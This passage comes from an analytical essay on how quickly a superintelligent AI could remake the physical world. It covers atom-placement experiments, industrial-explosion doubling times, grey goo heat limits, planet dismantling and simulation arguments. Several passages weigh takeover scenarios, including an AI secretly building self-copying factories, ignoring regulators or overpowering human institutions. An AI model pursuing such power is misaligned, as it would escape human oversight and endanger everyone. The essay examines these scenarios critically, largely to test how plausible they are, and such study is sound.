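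One of these papers simulated a tool that carries a pair of carbon atoms and leaves them on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond to the carbon to carry it, so it may pull the carbon away again when it retreats. This happened in four of five simulated attempts. A later paper by the project's researchers reported that the same tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. Without an experiment, outsiders had little way of knowing which simulation was right.

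The one experimental group, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, began work on diamond in 2008. After ten months it had only a few blurry images of the surface. A microscope tip loses its atomic shape when it touches diamond, and the researchers then had to repair it on a metal sample. They had more success after switching to silicon, but nobody in the project ever placed carbon on diamond. Probably nobody could have deduced the problem with the tips from the Schrödinger equation.

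titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the existing pace of research, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had been much more optimistic. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest.

### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

Since then, a Canadian company called CBN Nano Technologies has done much of what the earlier project couldn't, using silicon instead of diamond. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers.

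An ordinary scanning microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface, and the exact arrangement of atoms on the tip is often unknown. The company reversed this setup by standing tall molecules on a silicon surface and moving a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule acts as both the microscope's tip and a chemical tool. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues introduced the method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) and used it to remove single hydrogen atoms. They succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter.

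In May 2026 the company reported adding atoms too. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on the chip, at about 4 degrees above absolute zero.

1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They remove a protective iodine atom from one of the tool molecules, exposing its pair of carbon atoms.
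3. They line up the chip with the tool, turn off the voltage, and bring the two closer in steps of less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each step, they take a picture to see whether anything has changed.
4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. When the chip moves away, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the carbon stays behind.

They repeated this to make an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms. They also added carbon to carbon, building two four-atom chains side by side.

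| Step in building the two chains | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

These rates are high for a single reaction but low for manufacturing. The chance that all four steps work the first time is about 70%. At the success rate in the top row, the chance of 100 successes in a row would be about one in a thousand. Drexler's machines would need billions of operations to make even a microscopic product, so they would have to be far more reliable or able to correct their own errors.

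The experiments also show how well calculations match what happens. Whether the carbon stays on the chip depends on which bond breaks. Cowie and colleagues used small stand-in molecules to calculate the strength of each bond and got almost the same value for both, 5.200 electronvolts for the tool's bond and 5.139 for the chip's. If anything, this suggests that the chip's bond would break and the carbon would stay on the tool. In the experiments, the carbon usually stayed on the chip, and a more detailed simulation of the whole movement reproduced that result.

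When the company tried the same tool on bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, report that it often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They wanted a tool that would always remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon with another carbon atom, as bond calculations suggested, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at a warmer 77 degrees above absolute zero. Theory had led to a design that worked, and a superintelligence might have this kind of success more often. But a tool that fails nearly 2% of the time could still succeed 163 times in a row, and only more tests can rule out a failure rate that high.

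Biostasis argues that these results substantially support Drexler's side of the debate with Smalley. Cryonicists have a strong interest in this conclusion because they hope molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies. The conclusion seems right about Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, since a tool can hold carbon and release it where the operator wants, without water. The results don't refute his other objection. More reactions work than before, but still only a few, and nobody has built even a simple molecular machine this way.

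### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky has often said that his argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology. Some of his defenders compared the scenario to a warning that a saboteur will sink a ship, perhaps by blowing up the boiler. They argued that showing the boiler can't explode doesn't make the ship safe. Others replied that people usually pick their clearest example, so if it fails, everyone should worry at least slightly less. Nanotechnology is especially relevant to claims about how independently and secretly an AI could act. An AI that could quickly build self-copying factories could do without human supply chains and might attack without any warning, while one that had to use ordinary laboratories would have a harder time hiding.

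Yudkowsky also argues that machines much stronger than living cells must be possible. In his view, flesh is weaker than diamond because the forces that hold a folded protein together are far weaker than the bonds in diamond. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so it rarely finds designs that need several new parts at once, such as freely rotating wheels, which it has produced only a few times. An intelligent designer could make all the changes together.

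As titotal pointed out, the weak links in proteins are often useful. An enzyme holds a molecule loosely enough to release it after the reaction, which was difficult with the early carbon tools. Yudkowsky's argument makes it plausible that better designs exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could find one without testing.

### Do cells already prove it?

Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from living cells. A single-celled alga is a solar-powered factory a few thousandths of a millimeter wide that makes complete copies of itself. Its ribosomes read genetic instructions and build proteins to match. Self-copying machines this small are therefore possible, and people can already change the genetic instructions.

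The existence of cells isn't enough to show that Drexler's proposal would work. A ribosome can only link amino acids into chains, so it isn't a general-purpose assembler. Cells also don't show that a machine made of diamond could copy itself. Nor do they show that anyone could design a new self-copying machine correctly on the first attempt, since life took more than three billion years of trial and error to reach its present designs.

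Biology may still be the quickest route for a superintelligence, since it could modify systems that already work. According to GiveWell, Drexler prefers to start with biological molecules and use them to build harder materials later. Designing a protein can be very fast. Scientists designed an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 in about two days, drawing on decades of earlier laboratory work, but testing it and getting it approved took most of a year.

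### Proofs and patients

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems without experiments. The Decoder reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the counterexample, but that checking it is extremely quick.

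Even when AI finds a drug, testing it in people still takes years. On September 9, 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last big test before approval. According to the company's announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

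A superintelligence could shorten part of drug testing by designing a better drug, because a trial of a more effective drug needs fewer patients. A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients in each of two groups, where *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. If *d* is 0.25, the trial needs about 256 patients per group. A trial of a drug with four times the benefit needs only about 16 per group. But if the disease takes a year to get noticeably worse, both trials last at least a year.

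Showing that a drug is safe requires a large trial, however well the drug works. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a dangerous reaction. A trial would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one such case. A perfect simulation of the human body would avoid the wait for trial results, but its makers would need data from patients to show that it was accurate.

Drug approval is a demanding standard, and an AI that wanted power could ignore regulators. It could also accept a high failure rate if it had enough materials and time to try again. But it would still have to find out whether its device worked, and it would have to build and test again after each failure.

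## How fast could machines rebuild the physical world?

Even if a superintelligence already had working designs for better robots, factories and power plants, building them in large numbers would take time. The most detailed estimates suggest that, with known technology, energy output would take about four years to double the first time, about two more years to double again, and one to two years for each doubling after that. Rebuilding the world within days would require machines that copy themselves almost as fast as microbes do.

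### A thousandfold in ten doublings

The doubling time is how long something growing at a steady percentage rate takes to become twice as large. Ten doublings multiply it by 2^10, or 1,024. A thousandfold expansion of industry takes ten years if industry doubles every year, and ten months if it doubles every month. To finish in a week, everything involved, including mines, power stations and chip plants, would have to double about every 17 hours.

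Human industry has never come close to that pace. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report that during the Second World War, American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year and synthetic rubber production 4.65-fold. Some living things grow fast enough. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, according to Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026). Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, reports that the fastest bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes.

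| What grows | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter production, wartime | 8 months | 7 years |
| US synthetic rubber production, wartime | 5 months | 4.5 years |
| Fastest algae | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Fastest bacteria | 15–20 minutes | About 3 hours |

Insects fall in between. A fruit fly takes about ten days to grow from egg to adult, so if every pair left 100 surviving offspring, the population would double roughly every two days, which is still too slow to meet the one-week target.

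None of these rates can last long. The United States made weapons quickly by converting car factories, which already had buildings, steel and workers. An economy growing a thousandfold has to make those too. Bacteria grow that fast only while they have the right food, temperature and acidity.

### Robots in 2026

Robots would have to do most of the building, and so far few exist that could do it. The figures below are Denain and Rivière's estimates.

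| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot prices are already low. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. But the robot would have to be able to do the job, and most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work. People buy them mainly for research or marketing, so their six-month doubling time may not last.

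Denain and Rivière consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them soared. The first obstacle would be building factories, which takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The next would be the supply of precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year.

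Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year would be clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Ten million robots running nonstop could work as many hours as about 44 million full-time employees, but billions of people do physical work. However, the production estimate assumes that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that build robots.

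### The industrial explosion

That feedback loop is the subject of Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025), which divides the process into three stages.

1. **AI directs human workers.** Better instructions and management make people more productive. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If that took four years, output would double about every 14 months.
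2. **Robots build robots.** Machines replace human physical labor, and the whole system of factories and robots copies itself about once a year. This estimate assumes today's physical technology and full automation of mental work.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Machines that build with atomic precision take over. In a later podcast, Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

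The third stage has by far the weakest support, because nobody has built even a simple molecular machine by placing atoms one at a time. The main reason to expect such speed is that small machines move their parts over shorter distances. In a reply to *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, a reader of Binder's series estimated that a self-copying machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, assuming nonstop work and cheap, short-lived equipment. Some processes, such as heating things in ovens, don't speed up in the same way.

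Binder has tested the second stage in much more detail, using US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. If all output goes into more machines, and each unit of capital produces *g* new units a year after replacing what wears out, the economy doubles every ln 2 / *g* years. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives *g* as 0.79 when factories run around the clock, which makes the doubling time about 10.5 months. If buildings take six months to put up, the doubling time rises to about 13 months.

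Today's economy can't do this because it can't manufacture workers. Extra factories would stand idle without workers to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce rather than reinvesting it. Robots would remove that limit. An economy that reinvested only half its output and consumed the rest would still double every 20 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, and factories kept their present hours, doubling would take just over two years.

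The economy would also have to change what it makes before it could grow this fast, because it now produces many houses and consumer services but too few machine tools. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder models this shift while keeping living standards at least at today's level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but energy output takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

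Chip plants could slow the rebuilding. By Binder's figures, a US aluminum plant has to run for about 38 days before the supplies it has used embody as much electricity as went into building it. A chip plant has to run for 235 days. One reader thought that expanding such a complex industry, with its long waits for equipment, could slow everything else down. Binder doubted this because chips are a small part of the total investment, but had not studied the problem in detail.

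These calculations show how fast production could grow if AI could do every job and investors wanted as much growth as possible. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### Would the world adopt it that fast?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet and to spread at a similar pace. They distinguish inventing a technology, turning it into useful products and getting society to adopt it. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool based on it is an application, and adoption is law firms using the tool widely. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption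 in safety-critical work trails technical ability by decades.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), distinguishes two parts of adoption. People first have to learn to use a tool, which tends to happen slowly but predictably. Organizations and laws may then have to change, which is much less predictable. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

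Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay hardly discussed self-improvement. They replied that it wouldn't change their conclusion, because the limits they describe lie outside the AI system. For example, a medical device designed by a model would still need outside approval, even if the model could redesign itself. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that transforming society at great speed would require the entire economy to improve itself, including its courts, regulations and old computer systems.

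*AI is not normal technology* (2026) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields, but argues that they still understate AI's impact. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled laborers than like cars or trains, because an employer can simply give them a task. Countries that banned AI workers would also fall behind countries that didn't.

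A more fundamental reply is that an AI-run economy need not wait for people to adopt anything. A robot-run mine can supply a robot-run steel mill, which supplies a robot factory, without any hospital or law firm changing how it works. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy all the products, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another compared this to building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on whether the native animals want the goods. Rival governments might also want unlimited quantities of weapons.

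This answers the objection about customers better than the objection about law. The mine and the mill still need land, permits and connections to the power grid, and people control all of these. An AI-run economy could avoid human institutions only if governments let it or it could overpower them.

Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at worst, a "rounding error" when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of the century, but a delay of a few years would rule out a hard takeoff, which is supposed to happen within months. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

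### Ore, sunlight and heat

Most raw materials would not stop the economy's first few doublings. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much mining equipment per ton as the best ores ran out, but mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would avoid this, but at present costs it would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

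Energy also sets a more basic limit on how fast an economy can grow. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it, and an economy that runs on such panels can't keep growing faster than that allows. In the fourth part of the series, Binder designs a solar power system for the fastest possible growth, assuming decades of engineering progress. The panels are thin plastic films that last only a year. Even including the power lines and the factories that make everything, the system could double in ten days to a month.

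This limit applies only to energy, and robots or chips might take longer to multiply. Nanotechnology wouldn't automatically allow faster growth, since moving power across a country takes heavy cables however they are made. But if tiny machines did all their work where the sunlight fell, Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days.

Growth this fast would soon run out of land. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and Binder estimates that solar panels on all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000. That is about 333 times as much, or fewer than nine doublings, so solar panels on land couldn't power a thousandfold expansion.

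Another energy source would run into the problem of waste heat. A thousandfold increase in power use would release about a tenth as much heat as the Earth receives from the sun. Under Freitas's simple heat balance, which ignores greenhouse gases, that would warm the surface by about 7°C.

### Grey goo

The most extreme scenario is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines consume all living things to make more of themselves. Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that such machines could reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days". Freitas, who works on molecular machines, examined how fast this could happen if someone managed to build self-copying ones.

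Self-replicating machines would consume living matter because it supplies both carbon and energy. The living matter on a square meter of land holds about ten times as much energy as the same area receives from a cloudless day of sunlight. Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to run the machines. Freitas estimated that the simplest possible machine would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. In theory, the descendants of a single machine could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

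Distance and scarce elements would slow the machines down. Wind would take about a month to carry them around the world from one place, or 40 minutes if they were released at a million sites. Published designs contain up to 8% sulfur, compared with 0.2% in the human body, so waiting for sulfur could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines releases 100 megajoules of heat, about as much as the chemical processes in Drexler's designs would.

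1. The final doubling, when the machines consume the second half of the biosphere, releases about 5 × 10^23 joules.
2. A planet 4°C warmer gives off about 10^16 watts more than it receives from the sun.
3. Getting rid of the heat at that rate takes about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 19 months.

Machines that tolerated more heat could work faster. If they warmed the surface to the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take about 12 days. With the most efficient chemistry Drexler thought possible, it could take as little as 1,000 seconds, but nobody has a design that would achieve this. So the calculation doesn't prove that grey goo would be slow. Freitas concluded that people watching for it could detect it early, because fast machines would be hot.

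McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected that the machines could release heat in ways that would not slow them down. Freitas had calculated that burning the whole biosphere would warm the oceans and land by only about 0.01°C if the heat spread evenly. But he had anticipated the objection, arguing that the machines would be touching the material they consumed, so most of the heat would stay with them and that material. Machines that could carry heat away efficiently would weaken his argument, but they would need extra equipment and take longer to copy.

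### What separates years from days

Making machines more productive isn't enough to get from years to days, because new factories take time to build. Binder shows this with a simple model in which everything the economy produces becomes useful only after a delay *L*. The growth rate *λ* then satisfies

*λ* = *g* *e*^(−*λL*)

where *g* is again the yearly output of each unit of capital. The table starts with an economy that would double once a year without any delay.

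| Productivity of the machines | Doubling time, no delay | Doubling time, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 12 months | 16 months |
| 10 times higher | 5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 100 times higher | 4 days | 7 weeks |

With the delay, a hundredfold improvement in the machines speeds up growth only about tenfold. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build factories in three to six months. But an economy that doubled every 17 hours would have to double about 260 times during a six-month construction project.

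Bacteria avoid these delays because each cell contains all the machinery it needs and takes its materials from its immediate surroundings. A robot factory depends on mines, smelters, chip plants and power lines, which all have to grow too. To double within days, an economy would need self-copying machines that had almost no supply chain, that could find energy and materials wherever they were, and that nobody could stop. Estimated doubling times with ordinary factories, even excellent ones, range from months to years.

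A physical disaster could happen much faster than an industrial transformation. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient.

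## Could a computation transform the universe, or reality itself?

A superintelligence on Earth could not transform the universe within months, because light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and no known influence travels faster. Over much longer periods, known physics would let machines spread far and convert a lot of matter. The claim that a computation could change reality itself, rather than the things in it, has much weaker support.

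### Matter turned into computers

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, expected robots to spread into space and compete for matter. As free territory ran out, they would have to make better use of what they already held, until every movement of matter was part of some computation. The inhabited universe would then be a "cyberspace". Moravec estimated how much it could hold:

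1. The solar system contains about 10^56 atoms.
2. If 100 atoms store one bit, they store 10^54 bits in total.
3. A human mind with a simulated body and surroundings needs about 10^18 bits, so a city of a million people needs 10^24.
4. The solar system therefore has room for 10^30 such cities.

This storage estimate includes no timetable or design for the machine. It also counts the Sun, which holds more than 99% of the solar system's matter. If the robots left the Sun alone, the number of cities would fall about a thousandfold. In a 1995 prediction collected by Elon University, Moravec went further and expected activity at the subatomic level, with matter no longer "as we know it". But he conceded in *The Senses Have No Future* that nobody can guess how robots would do such things, because physicists have not yet found the exact rules of matter and space.

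Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which divides history into six epochs. In the last, he predicts, "the universe wakes up" as intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes matter for computation. He repeated the prediction in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he calls the result "computronium", matter organized to compute as densely as possible.

Kurzweil's timeline is much slower than a hard takeoff. In a 2002 talk that Edge published as *The Intelligent Universe*, he expected intelligence to fill the solar system in the 22nd century. He thought it could fill the universe within 300 years, but only if there is a way around the speed of light, a possibility he labeled a conjecture. The 300-year figure is based on computing capacity continuing to grow a thousandfold every decade. Thirty decades of that growth would multiply capacity by 10^90,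 roughly the number of bits that all the particles in the universe could store.

If light speed is a real limit, that growth can't continue. Machines expanding in every direction at the speed of light would occupy a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of the time. The volume would grow eightfold between year 100 and year 200, but only about 3.4-fold over the next century. After 300 years the sphere would reach 300 light-years from Earth, in a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across.

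### How much computing does physics allow?

Today's computers are far from the limits set by physics. The physicist Rolf Landauer identified one in 1961, when he showed that erasing a bit of information must release at least *k*_B*T* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A 30-watt laptop working at that limit could erase about 10^22 bits a second. Today's chips use many thousands of times the minimum energy.

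Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that an operation that can be reversed, such as turning a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, need not release any heat. A computer could in principle use only such operations, though it would eventually need to erase its memory or keep adding more.

Energy also limits speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can switch between clearly different states at most 2*E*/(*πħ*) times a second, where *ħ* is a constant of nature. Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer that devotes all the energy in its mass to computing:

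- By *E* = *mc*², one kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules.
- The formula then allows about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.
- Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor gets less energy and runs more slowly.

That energy equals about 21 megatons of TNT, so the "ultimate laptop" would resemble a hydrogen bomb more than a chip. A leading AI chip would have to double in speed roughly 100 times to reach the physical limits. Fundamental physics therefore allows computers vastly faster than today's, but Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits.

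Large computers are also limited by the time their parts take to communicate. A signal would need more than six minutes to cross a computer built around the Sun at Mercury's distance, which would feel like 12 years to a mind that thought a million times faster than a person. Moravec also noticed that fixed places seem to move farther apart as thought speeds up. A very large and very fast machine might therefore act less like one mind than like a society of separate minds exchanging slow messages.

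### Taking the Earth apart

Some versions of the story have an AI dismantle the Earth for raw material. The smallest amount of energy this could take follows from gravity. For a ball of uniform density with mass *M* and radius *R*, pulling all the matter apart takes

*U* = 3*GM*²/(5*R*)

where *G* is the gravitational constant. The Earth's mass is 5.97 × 10^24 kilograms and its radius is 6.37 × 10^6 meters, so *U* is about 2.2 × 10^32 joules. The real figure is about 11% higher because the Earth is denser toward the center. According to the Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant*, from Australia's weather agency, the Sun gives off 3.86 × 10^26 watts, of which the Earth intercepts 1.75 × 10^17. Dividing the energy by the power gives the time.

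| Source of power | Time to supply 2.2 × 10^32 joules |
|---|---|
| All the energy people use now, about 18 terawatts | 390 billion years |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 40 million years |
| The Sun's whole output | 1 week |

An AI limited to the Earth and the sunlight that reaches it therefore could not dismantle the planet in any period that matters to people. Known ways of using nuclear fuel would not help much. Fusing all the heavy hydrogen in the oceans, which is far easier to fuse than ordinary hydrogen, would supply less than a tenth of the energy needed.

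Suppose the AI had enough power anyway and finished in a year. If just 1% of the energy became heat on the ground, the Earth's surface would have to reach about 7,000°C to radiate it away, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun.

The calculation doesn't rule out dismantling the Earth slowly with power from a huge number of solar collectors in space. Even without removing any material from the planet, machines could endanger everyone living here by covering the land or ruining the climate.

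### Mercury in 31 years

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how a civilization might get those collectors. Their 2013 paper, *Eternity in six hours*, proposed taking apart Mercury, which is small and close to the Sun.

1. Machines start with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury.
2. They turn a third of the sunlight into usable power and spend a tenth of that power on launching material into space.
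3. Half of the material becomes new solar collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit.
4. The new collectors send power back to Mercury, and the digging speeds up.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can do every task without people, including building more machines. Under their assumptions, the machines would dismantle Mercury in 31 years, doing most of the digging in the last four. They thought such technology was plausible over the next few millennia, but didn't predict that an AI would soon invent it.

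The five-year wait for new collectors largely determines how long the job takes. If the wait shrank to a month, the same arithmetic would give a total of about two years. But heat could be a much bigger problem than the study allows for. Pulling Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and the machines use about ten times that in total, because nine-tenths of their power goes into processing or waste. If a tenth of the total ended up as heat at the planet during the last four years, the surface would have to reach more than 7,000°C to radiate it away. Keeping the surface near 1,200°C would make the job take more than 2,000 years, unless the machines could carry most of the heat away. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as a worry but don't include it in their timetable.

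### Six hours of sunlight, millions of years of travel

A civilization with collectors around the Sun could launch self-copying probes at other galaxies. In the study, each probe delivers a 30-gram "replicator" that builds everything else on arrival. A fixed launcher accelerates the probe, which carries its own rocket for slowing down. The table shows how long the collectors would need to gather enough energy for every launch.

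| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to gather the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of light speed | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The "six hours" in the title is therefore only the time needed to gather the energy. At 80% of light speed, a probe would need about three million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and the farthest targets are billions of years away. Many visible galaxies are out of reach at any speed because the expansion of the universe carries them away too fast.

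The results also depend heavily on the size of the replicator. Nobody has built a 30-gram machine that can copy itself on an asteroid, let alone one that also contains an AI. Armstrong and Sandberg took 500 tons as a cautious upper limit, based on a 1980 design. At that mass, the fusion version would need the Sun's output for 11,400 years.

They consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with roughly the energy of a grenade. They estimate that about 31 probes would have to launch for one to survive the longest trip. Because the risk compounds with distance, ten times as much dust would raise that number to more than 700 trillion.

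The study was mainly about aliens. If spreading between galaxies is this easy, another civilization should have done it already. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that civilizations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us at half the speed of light if they had set out two billion years ago. Nobody has seen any sign of them. Kurzweil concludes that humanity is probably ahead of any other civilization. Alternatively, some step in the plan may be much harder than it looks. Armstrong and Sandberg think that unlikely, since the obstacle would have to stop every civilization, but the lack of any sign of aliens is a reason to be less sure of their result.

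### Tipler's Omega Point

Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on self-improvement expects the infinities in their growth models to occur in reality. The physicist Frank Tipler, however, predicted a real infinity at the end of the universe. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he argued that the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse. Intelligent life, having spread everywhere by then, would steer the collapse so that the universe shrank faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences would supply energy.

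As the end approached, the energy would grow without limit, and each step of computation could take less time than the one before. Infinitely many steps would fit into the finite time left, so simulated people could experience endless life. Tipler called the final state the Omega Point, identified it with God, and expected it to bring back, as simulations, everyone who had ever lived.

Tipler's Omega Point theory makes a testable prediction, that the universe will collapse, and the best current evidence is against it. In 1998, two teams studying distant exploding stars found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Tipler later suggested that life could end the acceleration by destroying ordinary matter on an enormous scale, though nobody has observed the process he relies on. Some measurements since 2024 hint that the acceleration may be weakening, but that would not be enough to produce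 a collapse, and Tipler's theory also needs life to control the collapse.

### Are we already in a simulation?

Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) asks whether our own world might be a computation. Suppose advanced civilizations can simulate the lives of their ancestors, and each simulation contains about as many people as real history did. Let *p* be the share of civilizations like ours that go on to run such simulations, and *N* the average number each of them runs. The share of all people with lives like ours who are simulated is then

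*pN* / (*pN* + 1)

If one civilization in a million runs simulations and each of those runs a billion, *pN* is 1,000 and about 99.9% of such people are simulated. If each runs only a thousand, the share drops to about 0.1%.

Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach the necessary technology, almost none that reach it want to run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. He suggested dividing belief roughly evenly among them. Moravec had been bolder in 1992, writing that the present moment "almost certainly is" a replay in some future mind. He assumed that such minds would exist and take an interest in the human past, which leaves out Bostrom's first two possibilities.

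Computing power would not be a serious obstacle if Bostrom's estimates are right. He estimated that simulating every human thought in history would take up to 10^36 operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 operations a second, so it would finish in at most a millionth of a second. A more basic objection is that a simulated brain might not be conscious. If it isn't, then we aren't simulated, because we have experiences. It is also odd to use our world's physics to estimate what computers can do in the simulators' world, where the laws might be different.

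Physicists can test particular versions of the simulation hypothesis. In 2012 Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage considered a simulation that divides space into a cubic grid. The most energetic cosmic rays might then arrive in a pattern aligned with the grid. Finding the pattern would be striking, but its absence would rule out only simulations with a coarse enough grid. No experiment can rule out simulations in general, because the simulators could have used another method or could edit the results. The Omega Point, by contrast, led to a prediction that appears to be false.

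### Could an AI rewrite the rules?

Even if we live in a simulation, an AI inside it might not be able to change the laws of physics. The best analogy for such a change is from 2016, when a player of *Super Mario World* used a series of exact movements to exploit a bug and write a different game, *Flappy Bird*, into the console's memory. From inside the game, this would look like a change in the laws of nature.

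But the player had outside knowledge of how the console worked, and the game contained a bug. Nobody has found a similar bug in physics. An AI could search for one, but finding it would look much like discovering new physics through an ordinary experiment, so even a success might not show that the world was a simulation.

The universe may also be a "computer" only in a loose sense. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated how many operations it could have performed since it began, but he presented them as something one can choose to regard as a computation. A falling stone can likewise count as computing its own path, but that doesn't let anyone change how gravity works.

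The idea of an AI that edits reality draws heavily on fiction. In Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question* (1956), a computer outlives the universe and then starts a new one. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (published online in 2002), a computer that must protect people learns to manipulate matter directly. It becomes all-powerful almost at once and rebuilds the universe as something like a simulation in which nobody can die. Even in the novel, the computer needs more than intelligence to do this, because it relies on a new physical effect that Williams invented.

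### Does running a computation create a world?

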